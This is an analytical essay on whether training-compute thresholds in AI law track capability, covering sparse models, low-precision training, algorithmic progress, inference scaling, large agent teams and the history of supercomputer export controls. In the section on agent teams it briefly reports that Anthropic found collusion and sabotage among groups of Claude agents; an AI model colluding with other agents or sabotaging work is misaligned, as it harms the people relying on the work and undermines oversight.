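The active parameter count is the right one to use, because a threshold applies to operations performed. Using DeepSeek's total count in the formula would put the model at six times the EU's threshold, when it is at a third of it.

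Parameters that one token doesn't use still help the model because they store information used for other tokens. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other researchers' results that using sparse experts improves a model about as much as doubling its training compute. A sparse model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would then match a dense one trained with 10^26, so a threshold that counts operations could cover the dense model but not the sparse one. The sparse model requires more memory and more traffic between chips, neither of which adds to the count.

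### Low-precision arithmetic

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and an 8-bit number 256. Recent chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so a developer who switches to 8-bit can perform up to twice as many operations on the same chips in the same time. Each 8-bit operation handles less information but counts the same towards a threshold.

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2024) describes the rounding in low-precision training as reducing a model's "effective parameter count". This effect can be small with careful engineering. DeepSeek's technical report for V3 compared 8-bit with 16-bit training on smaller models and found a difference in loss of less than 0.25%. At the loss that the 2022 scaling law gives for 10^25 FLOP, closing a 0.25% gap would take about 20% more compute, so each 8-bit operation in that test contributed at least about four-fifths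 as much to training as a 16-bit one.

Lower precision makes the operation count slightly too high for the model's capability. It mainly saves time and money, since a company can reach a compute threshold in perhaps half the time on the same chips.

### How fast the value of an operation rises

The best-known historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which models could improve with time as well as with parameters and data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of text prediction halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over the period. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites this alongside two other estimates, which put the gain at about three and four times a year.

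The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because compute grew over the same years and gains from scale can easily appear in a statistical model as gains over time. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time, including its activation functions, normalisation and optimiser. Most had provided less than a twofold gain. Multiplying all the individual gains since the LSTM gave 21.7-fold, but the improvements overlapped, and their combined gain was only 7.9-fold. Including other researchers' estimates for sparse experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76-fold.

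They explain most of the missing gain by scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with compute, so an innovation that looks modest in a small experiment becomes very valuable in a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for sparse experts, worth 1.1 times as much compute at 10^20 FLOP and four times as much at 10^25. When Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, they got this breakdown:

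| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between parameters and data | 3.7× |
| Everything else in their analysis | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two changes depend on scale and account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation is bold and the trend has to hold over a further 100,000-fold increase. An earlier abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put the total at 6,930, and a later version halved it. The revision doesn't affect the main finding, but it shows how sensitive the total is to small changes in the fitted curves.

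If gains depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on the baseline used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues find that a series of ever-larger sparse transformers improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs of the same compute, but its advantage over dense transformers stays at a factor of two. A lawmaker who wants to lower a threshold each year to keep up with algorithmic progress would first have to choose a baseline.

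*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests a different explanation for the same result. Developers may have found algorithms that favour large runs because they were planning large runs. If a law or a chip shortage limited compute, researchers might look for methods that work better at a fixed size. The historical pattern is therefore weak evidence that limiting compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

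In small models, data probably matters more than any of these changes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one public training recipe and one public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025 and combined them in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. They doubt that large models gain as much from data selection, since a large model can train on poor text without much harm. They also think the main value of better recipes was to make larger runs possible. This is another way a small experiment can understate a gain that depends on scale.

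Estimates based on test results since 2023 are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line to the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. Epoch AI found published estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and its best guess for all training, including the later stages, is ten times a year. Gundlach's estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is near the bottom of that range because it holds data and model size fixed.

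| What the estimate covers | Fall in compute needed, per year | Time for a 10^26 model to need only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, published models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 2.2 years |
| The same period, reconstructed from experiments | 2.1× | 3.1 years |
| Data and recipes at 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.9× | 3.6 years |
| Algorithms at fixed data and size | 1.6× | 4.9 years |
| Cheapest model to reach given test scores, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 7–10 months |
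| Epoch AI's best guess for all training | 10× (80% range 2–50×) | 1 year (7 months to 3.3 years) |

The high estimates measure how quickly someone can catch up with an existing model, which is easier than leading because a follower can train on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities using 3% of the teacher's training compute. The Commission leaves a parent model's training out of the total, so the compute it counts would fall just as steeply. The low estimates exclude distillation and post-training, a serious omission for a threshold because the law applies to finished models. A rate of three to ten times a year seems the most useful assumption for planning, with the upper end more likely for models that follow the frontier.

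Developers who train small models for longer than is compute-optimal deliberately get less from each operation than they could. Patel and Han report that frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained" relative to the 2022 scaling law. If that means 100 times as many tokens per parameter, the 2022 equation gives a reducible error about 28% higher than the best split of the same compute between parameters and tokens would. A well-balanced run could reach the same loss with a fifth of the compute. This reduction in efficiency is much larger than the 10% or so that batch size probably causes, although the equation's constants may not hold so far from the runs used to fit them.

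### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Most estimates of algorithmic progress rely on public models, but in November 2026 OpenAI published its own record. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pre-training. OpenAI measured the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, on internal code it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

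Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The exponent in the 2022 scaling law gives a rough conversion from loss to compute. If half of a loss of 0.9 is irreducible, then with unchanged methods a fall of 0.022 would take 1.4 times as much compute, and a fall of 0.156 would take 16 times as much. Training runs have grown about fourfold a year, so better methods would have had to produce much of the larger fall. But if none of the loss is irreducible, the larger fall would take only 3.5 times as much compute, and the growth of training runs could explain all of it. OpenAI did not publish training compute alongside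 the losses, so the published record isn't enough to tell which account is right.

LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the curve shows OpenAI catching up. In gw's account, the company had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research and used chips it had acquired in the meantime. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also attributes the pause to limited chip supply. OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics chips at the start of the year, by one estimate, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000. If so, progress was slow in those years partly because compute for pre-training hardly grew, which supports the view that compute is a driver of progress.

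The measurement is also open to doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the set of test code is small, and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. That change came in 2024, however, so it would not explain a break in 2026.

A limit based on loss would avoid some weaknesses of one based on counting operations. Redundant operations wouldn't affect it, and better pre-training methods wouldn't exempt a developer. But nobody can measure the loss until the model exists, companies would have to agree on a test text, and developers could put more effort into reinforcement learning, whose effects the loss doesn't measure. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on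 it.

### How well compute predicts capability

To compare models that took different tests, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assume that

score = σ(a × (M − T))

where M is the model's capability, T the test's difficulty, a the steepness of the test, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test scores 50%. The fit uses neither dates nor training compute, so any link between compute and capability has to come from the test results. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

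On the original scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 a year. GPT-4o scored 1.77 and o3, a reasoning model, scored 2.51, a gap equal to 16 months of progress at that rate. Yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the two had roughly the same pretraining loss, and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The larger GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, slightly below the small reasoning model o1-mini. The size of their pretraining runs would be a poor guide to what these models could do.

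In 2026, by contrast, the loss fell much faster, but neither the Epoch index nor a second capability index broke its trend, Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that index scores for open reasoning models with the same loss still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models. Roughly half of recent progress among open models therefore came from something other than better prediction.

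*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the most complete study of compute itself. It covers training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times more compute raised a typical model's score from, for example, 50% to 69%. Differences in compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all models and 45% among major developers.

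For the best model of each period, compute explained 77% of performance at the start and 88% at the end. Defenders of thresholds can fairly cite these figures, but frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold in the data, and over such a range it outweighs nearly everything else. A legal threshold has to separate models whose operation counts may differ by only a factor of two or ten.

Mertens and colleagues found that models differ widely in efficiency even after allowing for compute, release period and developer. A model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th, and 186 times as much on a hard mathematics test. If the spread is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, a model at the 90th percentile can match a typical 10^26 FLOP model with about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just above the EU's threshold and far below California's. McCandlish's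 disclosure about the Claude models fits this pattern.

Some of the 41-fold spread must come from errors in the compute estimates and from models that specialise in skills the test doesn't cover. The data end before most reasoning models appeared, and those models probably widened the true spread.

Taken at face value, and assuming a bell curve, the spread implies that a model with ten times the compute of another from the same developer and period will score higher about 87% of the time, and a model with twice the compute 63% of the time. Redundant work has a much smaller effect. If two such models have equal operation counts but 10% of one model's operations are redundant, that model's chance of scoring higher drops from 50% to about 48%.

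## What parallel sampling and teams of agents add after training

The compute used to train a finished model is fixed, but its owner can still get better results by using more compute on each problem. The model can try the same problem many times, reason for longer, or work in a team of copies, all of which use inference compute. A dense model uses about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so one with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^15 FLOP to write 10,000 tokens. It would have to do this 50 billion times to use 10^26 FLOP.

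### Many attempts at one problem

Language models choose each token partly at random, so a model that fails at a problem once may solve it on another try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 1% chance per attempt, 10 attempts give a 9.6% chance of at least one success, 100 give 63% and 300 give 95%.

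Independent attempts don't need each other's results, so 300 sets of chips can make 300 attempts at once. This saves a great deal of time, but on average about 68% of the operations are unnecessary. Making the attempts one at a time and stopping at the first success would give the same 95% chance of success within 300 attempts, but would take only 95 attempts on average.

In the best-known early experiments, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024, *Large Language Monkeys*) gave the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software faults. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Giving the DeepSeek model five attempts at every fault cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6%, while giving the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet one attempt at each cost $51 and solved 26.7%.

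If the model had had the same 15.9% chance of solving every fault, five attempts would have solved 58% of them and 250 would have solved practically all. The real gains were smaller because the chances varied. The model solved some faults easily but failed in all 250 attempts on 44% of the faults.

More attempts help only if the model can occasionally produce a correct answer. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, which had seen less code in training, solved none with 10,000 attempts.

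Sampling a small model many times is sometimes a better use of computation than using a large one. For the same number of operations, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 found correct answers to more mathematics problems than the 70-billion version, but the larger model was almost always better on competitive programming.

### Recognising the right answer

The software faults came with tests that could pick out a working repair. Without such a checker, a correct answer among thousands of wrong ones is of little use. Brown and colleagues found that the share of mathematics problems in one set with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When they chose an answer by majority vote, a separate reward model's score, or a combination of the two, the largest improvement from 100 times more computation was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

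*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) explains why voting stops helping. If a model is right 90% of the time on one two-choice question and 40% of the time on another, a single attempt at each gives an average score of 65%. With thousands of votes, the model almost always gets the first question right and the second wrong, so the average falls to 50%. Using a perfect checker instead of voting would raise it to 100%. When there are many possible wrong answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it is the most common.

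Even a fairly good checker can accept mostly wrong answers when correct ones are rare. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct and the checker accepts 1% of the wrong ones. Only about 9% of the accepted answers will then be correct, however many attempts the model makes. Real checkers accept some wrong answers and also reject some correct ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the software problems had tests that gave inconsistent results, and that 35 of 122 programming problems had tests that rejected a solution listed as correct.

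### More attempts or longer reasoning

A model can make its attempts independently or use each one to improve on the last. Two recent comparisons reached opposite conclusions about which works better, probably because they controlled for different factors.

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared sequential and parallel reasoning with the same token budget. For example, with six attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each, each method could use up to 24,576 tokens. Sequential reasoning did better in 43 of 45 combinations of model, test and number of attempts. The largest gap was on a mathematics competition, where a large Qwen3 model scored 76.7% with sequential attempts and 30.0% with parallel ones.

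*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found that parallel attempts did better than sequential ones on mathematics and programming when the number of solutions was equal and reasoning was not limited. Models that could see their earlier answers reasoned much less and often repeated an answer almost word for word. One model answered 147 in consecutive attempts at a problem whose correct answer was 735. The longer input was not the main cause of the gap, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before a question did not lower the scores.

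The two results are compatible. A limit of 4,096 tokens can cut off a hard calculation, and a sequential method lets the model continue it. Without the limit, the first attempt runs to its end, and a fresh start is more likely to find a different approach. Gu and colleagues' parallel runs also used more reasoning tokens, so part of their advantage may have come from extra computation.

Sequential reasoning has a clearer advantage over parallel sampling when every step depends on the one before, which fits the earlier argument about serial depth. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 on long tasks of this kind. Taking a majority vote over many short answers helped only slightly. Letting the model reason step by step helped far more, with the same average number of tokens.

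Parallel attempts usually finish sooner than a single long chain of reasoning that uses a similar number of operations. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) calculates that it takes about 1.0 × 10^14 FLOP for a 7-billion-parameter model to write five answers of 1,000 tokens each and a smaller model to read them and write a final answer. A single 8,000-token chain of reasoning takes about 1.1 × 10^14 FLOP, but the model has to write its tokens one after another.

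Users can also pay to speed up sequential reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a normal price of $40 per million output tokens and a price of $80 for a mode that writes up to 2.5 times faster. Spending the same extra money on a second parallel attempt would not lengthen either attempt's reasoning.

### Parallel computation inside the model

A developer can also build parallel attempts into the model itself. Chen, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models*, add a different learned prefix to each of several copies of the input, run the copies through the same parameters at the same time, and combine the predictions with learned weights. For models trained on code, they found that n parallel streams had about the same effect on loss as increasing the number of parameters to

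P × (1 + 0.39 × ln n)

Using eight streams is therefore like using a model with 1.81 times as many parameters. For general text, the constant is 0.33 and the factor is 1.69. Test scores also improved. With eight streams, the score of the largest model, which has 4.4 billion parameters, rose from 39.2% to 45.4% on programming problems and from 57.2% to 59.6% on general ones.

Eight streams take about eight times as much arithmetic as one, while a model 1.81 times larger would take only 1.81 times as much, so about 77% of the operations are redundant. The benefit is in memory and speed. A chip that writes text for one user spends most of its time fetching parameters, which leaves its arithmetic units idle. With eight streams, it fills some of that idle time by using each parameter eight times per fetch. For a 1.6-billion-parameter model, eight streams added 22 times less memory and six times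 less delay than enlarging the model to reach the same performance.

The streams run during training too, so they raise the training count. The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D would not capture this increase, because the streams change neither the number of parameters nor the number of tokens. For the 4.4-billion-parameter model, trained on 42 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, but training with eight streams would take about 8.9 × 10^21. Developers can avoid most of the extra training compute by adding the streams near the end. For example, if only the last 2% of tokens used eight streams, the total would rise by 14%. Chen and colleagues also found that the method works when the main parameters are frozen, so a company could change the number of streams after training to suit each use.

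### What controlled tests of agent teams found

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a search or editing a file, then uses the result to choose the next one. Several agents can divide a job, but they have to use some of their tokens to share their findings.

The most careful comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, at Google and MIT. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and teams had the same tools, the same instructions and the same total budget for reasoning. The teams had four structures:

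- **Independent**: the agents work alone, and a program joins their results without checking them.
- **Centralised**: one agent divides the work, then checks and combines the results.
- **Decentralised**: the agents debate as equals until they agree.
- **Hybrid**: one agent directs the others, who can also message each other.

| Task | Single agent's success | Best team, change | Worst team, change |
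|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% |

The changes are relative, so the best finance team succeeded 63.1% of the time. Averaged over all tasks and structures, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent.

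The finance tasks divide naturally. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator combines their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the item. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, but the recipe took no time to look up and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was needed.

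Talking used up much of the budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, an independent team 11.4 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues fit the number of turns for n agents with

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.72

By this formula, going from five agents to ten triples the turns. If the token budget stays the same, each turn gets a third as many tokens. The formula is only a rough guide, because teams of the same size differed a lot. With three agents, a decentralised team took more than twice as many turns as an independent one.

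Another pattern held up better in the statistical checks. Teams tended to improve results little, or make them worse, on tasks that a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the time. If that is right, a team becomes less useful for any particular task as models improve, and the gains move to harder tasks.

The equal budget makes the comparison fair but limits what the results can show. Trials averaged 4,800 tokens, so each agent in a team of four had about 1,200, or roughly two pages of text. The experiment tests whether to divide a small budget, while a company that starts 1,000 agents usually multiplies its budget as well. The software repair and command-line tests also used only 20 problems for each combination, which leaves a typical margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The study describes its token budgets as equal, but it also reports that single agents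 had five times as many successes per token as hybrid teams, even though their success rates were nearly the same. Both can't be true of the same token count, so the figures for turns are safer to use.

Smaller experiments suggest that the best team size is often below ten. Kim and colleagues tested teams of one to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and a decentralised team of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, in building web applications, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, although total tokens kept rising as the team grew.

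Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when one can use another like a tool, sending a clear request and getting a clear result back. They do worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no hierarchy. In experiments with groups of Claude agents, Anthropic also found collusion and sabotage.

### Thousands of agents

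In 2026 companies ran teams far larger than any in these experiments. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that 10,000 agents produced the proof. They found it about 88 hours after the first agents started, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

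If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, they put in 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work for one agent. Suppose each agent used one chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s. Together, the chips could perform at most 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, less than a third of the EU's training threshold, and renting them would cost about $1.6 million at Heim and Koessler's price. With ten chips per agent, the maximum would be above the threshold. In either case, the chips would perform far fewer operations than the maximum, because generating text uses only a small part of their peak speed.

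We can't calculate the parallel efficiency from these figures. OpenAI set the agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, so the total includes work unrelated to fluids. It began after hearing rumours that two of the problems had been solved, which was a useful hint. Willison also describes a dispute over whether the model had benefited from two other mathematicians' unpublished drafts; OpenAI told them that it did not look up user data. To measure the efficiency, OpenAI would have to run the same model on the same problem with, say, 100 agents and see how much longer it took. If 100 agents needed a year, the 10,000 would have been almost perfectly efficient. If they needed two weeks, about 96% of the larger team's agent-hours would have been unnecessary.

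Two Anthropic results allow a rough comparison of team sizes. In September a team of dozens of agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents later did it again, and Anthropic's announcement of the model gives the time as 30 hours. If "dozens" means 50, 20 times as many agents finished in about a ninth of the time. Agent-hours would have risen from 13,200 to 30,000, making the larger team 44% as efficient as the smaller one.

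But that percentage compares two different systems. The September team used a model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and a specialised system called Prove2Me. The later, larger team used an early version of Fable 5.2 with general tools and a shared database. A better model would make the larger team look more efficient than it was, while giving up the specialised system could make it look less efficient.

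Both projects suited large teams unusually well. A long proof breaks into many smaller statements that agents can work on separately, and Lean can reliably check each finished piece. The controlled experiments also found gains when a task could be divided and someone checked the results. The experiments give much less reason to expect that 10,000 agents could plan a long chain of dependent actions better than one agent could.

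### Why the law leaves inference out

Ansari compared the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked order and Britain's voluntary approach, and found that none of them imposes a duty based on inference compute. The laws in California, New York and Illinois don't either. Inference compute counts only when it helps to train a model. In reinforcement learning, inference can take most of the compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite a 32-billion-parameter model for which inference took about four times as much compute as training.

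To show how much a training threshold could miss, Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 if the model can sample repeatedly or reason for longer. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the experiments suggest that extra inference compute would replace much more training compute on tasks with a reliable checker than on tasks without one.

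Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose adding inference to the measure:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

They leave the weights a and b open, and call the formula "straightforward, albeit imperfect". Suppose one model took 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 10^15 on a task, while another took 10^25 and uses 10^17. With base-10 logarithms and a = 1, the ranking depends entirely on b:

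| Weight on inference (b) | 10^26 training, 10^15 inference | 10^25 training, 10^17 inference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 29.75 | 29.25 |
| 0.5 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| 1 | 41 | 42 |

Jones's exchange rate for the board game Hex would make b about 0.85, but nothing suggests that the same number holds for writing software or designing a weapon.

No fixed weight could fit all the evidence. In the formula, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 adds the same amount to the score whether a checker picks the answer or the attempts vote. In Brown and colleagues' mathematics tests, the extra attempts would have gained more than 15 percentage points with a perfect checker, but gained less than one with the real methods. For agent teams, the same budget produced an 81% improvement on one task and a 70% loss on another. The formula also implies that enough inference can make up for any lack of training,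 but the Pythia models still failed after 10,000 attempts. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues conclude from their own analysis that tasks needing complex skills require a large model first, and benefit from longer reasoning only after that.

A regulator would also have to decide which inference to count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* separates the compute used for one request from the cumulative compute used to serve all users. The cumulative figure mostly measures popularity. Even if every request is simple, a model with 100 billion parameters that generates 1,000 tokens for each of a billion daily requests uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day and reaches 10^26 after 500 days.

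Compute per request is a closer measure of capability, but its normal level has changed quickly. The same paper, from February 2025, puts the efficient amount for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP at about 10^11 FLOP per request, and gives 10^14 as an example of a thousandfold increase. A model trained efficiently with 10^24 FLOP has about 90 billion parameters. By the usual formula of 2 FLOP per parameter, it needs about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP to write each token, so 10^11 is too little for one token and 10^14 is enough for about 550. A reasoning model of that size that writes 100,000 tokens before answering uses about 2 × 10^16 FLOP.

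A limit per request would also be easy to avoid, because independent attempts can be split across requests. A user who wanted 10,000 attempts at a problem could send 10,000 ordinary requests from several accounts and compare the answers on another computer. Long chains of reasoning are only slightly harder to split, since each request can include the previous answer.

The deeper difficulty is that inference compute varies with each use of a model, whereas training compute is a property of the model itself. The same model may answer a one-line question for one customer and run in a team of 1,000 agents for another. The developer can't know in advance how customers will use it, and if it has published the parameters, it may never find out. A law that held the developer responsible for the largest possible use would cover almost any model, while one based only on typical use would miss large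 teams of agents.

Some proposals would give cloud providers duties such as checking who their largest customers are and keeping records of what they run, as others have suggested for training. A team of thousands of agents needs so much hardware that it would be hard to hide from the company renting out the chips. But Ansari points out that training customers are few and book large machines for weeks, while inference arrives as a stream of small requests, often written by programs. Monitoring those requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording the size of a training run.

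Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. None was adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that ran the models itself. Customers who fine-tune a model can also remove its built-in controls. That leaves only the platform's controls, which are absent when someone runs a small model on their own computer.

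## What happened when export controls measured parallel computers

A law that counts operations could try to account for parallel efficiency by giving less weight to work spread over thousands of processors. The United States and its allies used this kind of correction from 1991 to 2006 to decide which computers needed an export licence. Their formula rated machines, estimating how much of its total speed a parallel computer could actually use.

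### Less credit for each extra processor

The measure was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. An exporter first worked out how many additions or multiplications each processor could do in a second. The exporter then multiplied this rate by 1/3 + b/96, where b is the length of the numbers in bits, so 64-bit arithmetic earned full credit and 32-bit arithmetic two-thirds. Finally, the exporter ranked the processors from fastest to slowest and combined them:

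CTP = T1 + c2 × T2 + … + cn × Tn

Each T is a processor's adjusted speed and each c is its credit. The credits appear in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule from the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls:

| Processor's place in the ranking | Credit with shared memory | Credit with fast data links |
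|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2–32 | 75% | 75% |
| 33–64 | 75% | 60% |
| 65–256 | 75% | 45% |
| 257 and above | 75% | 30% |

A link counted as fast if it carried at least 20 megabytes a second. Slower links reduced the credit proportionally, except for the first 12 processors if each was rated above 50 MTOPS. Exporters rated each computer on an ordinary local network separately, with no credit for the connection.

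Suppose several machines each have 64 processors of 40 MTOPS, so they all have a raw speed of 2,560 MTOPS:

| Connection between the 64 processors | CTP (MTOPS) | Share of raw speed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | 1,930 | 75% |
| Links of 20 megabytes a second | 1,738 | 68% |
| Links of 10 megabytes a second | 889 | 35% |
| Local network, one processor per computer | 40 | 2% |

From 1994, the control level for supercomputers was 1,500 MTOPS. The first two machines were above it and the other two were below, although all four had the same peak arithmetic speed.

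The credits fall as processors are added, much as parallel efficiency does in practice, but efficiency also depends on the task. With fast links, the formula rates 256 equal processors as worth 130 single ones, more than the speedup of 101 that the chess program achieved on the nCUBE. For 1,024 processors the formula gives 360, but Gustafson's group measured speedups above 1,000 on scientific problems, nearly three times as high.

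In 1997, a group of officials, academics and computer makers compared MTOPS ratings with delivered performance and found differences of a factor of two, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO. The group expected the gap to widen as designs changed.

### A level that rose nearly a thousandfold

Before CTP, the United States and Japan had kept a list of about ten named supercomputers. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, describe how manufacturers complained that this system was arbitrary, which helped bring about a published definition. The first numerical proposal, in 1988, was 160 million floating-point operations per second, the peak speed of the Cray-1. The two governments agreed on 195 MTOPS in 1991. Here are some of the later levels for exports to countries such as China and Russia:

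| Date | Control level (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the control threshold had been revised seven times since 1993 and had risen nearly a thousandfold over eight years, doubling about every ten months. It rose mainly because ordinary computers kept catching up. McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006) reports that most new desktop computers were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS by 2004. Even the slowest of these had four times the rating that defined a supercomputer ten years earlier.

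Goodman and colleagues proposed a more systematic way to choose the threshold, which was to set it above the performance that governments could no longer keep from spreading and below the performance that important military work required. In mid-1995 they put the lower limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, because small machines sold in large numbers through dealers were almost impossible to track and buyers could add processors later. They found one group of military applications starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000. That left room for a workable threshold, but they expected the lower limit to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. Goodman and Wolcott repeated the analysis with Patrick Homer in 1998. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker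 than before.

The government did not follow the method closely. Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based the 190,000 figure on the market and on what it thought it could control. Computers at or below that level met 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. The government had also relied on industry's forecast that ten companies would soon sell machines near the new level, but when GAO contacted the companies, only one was making them.

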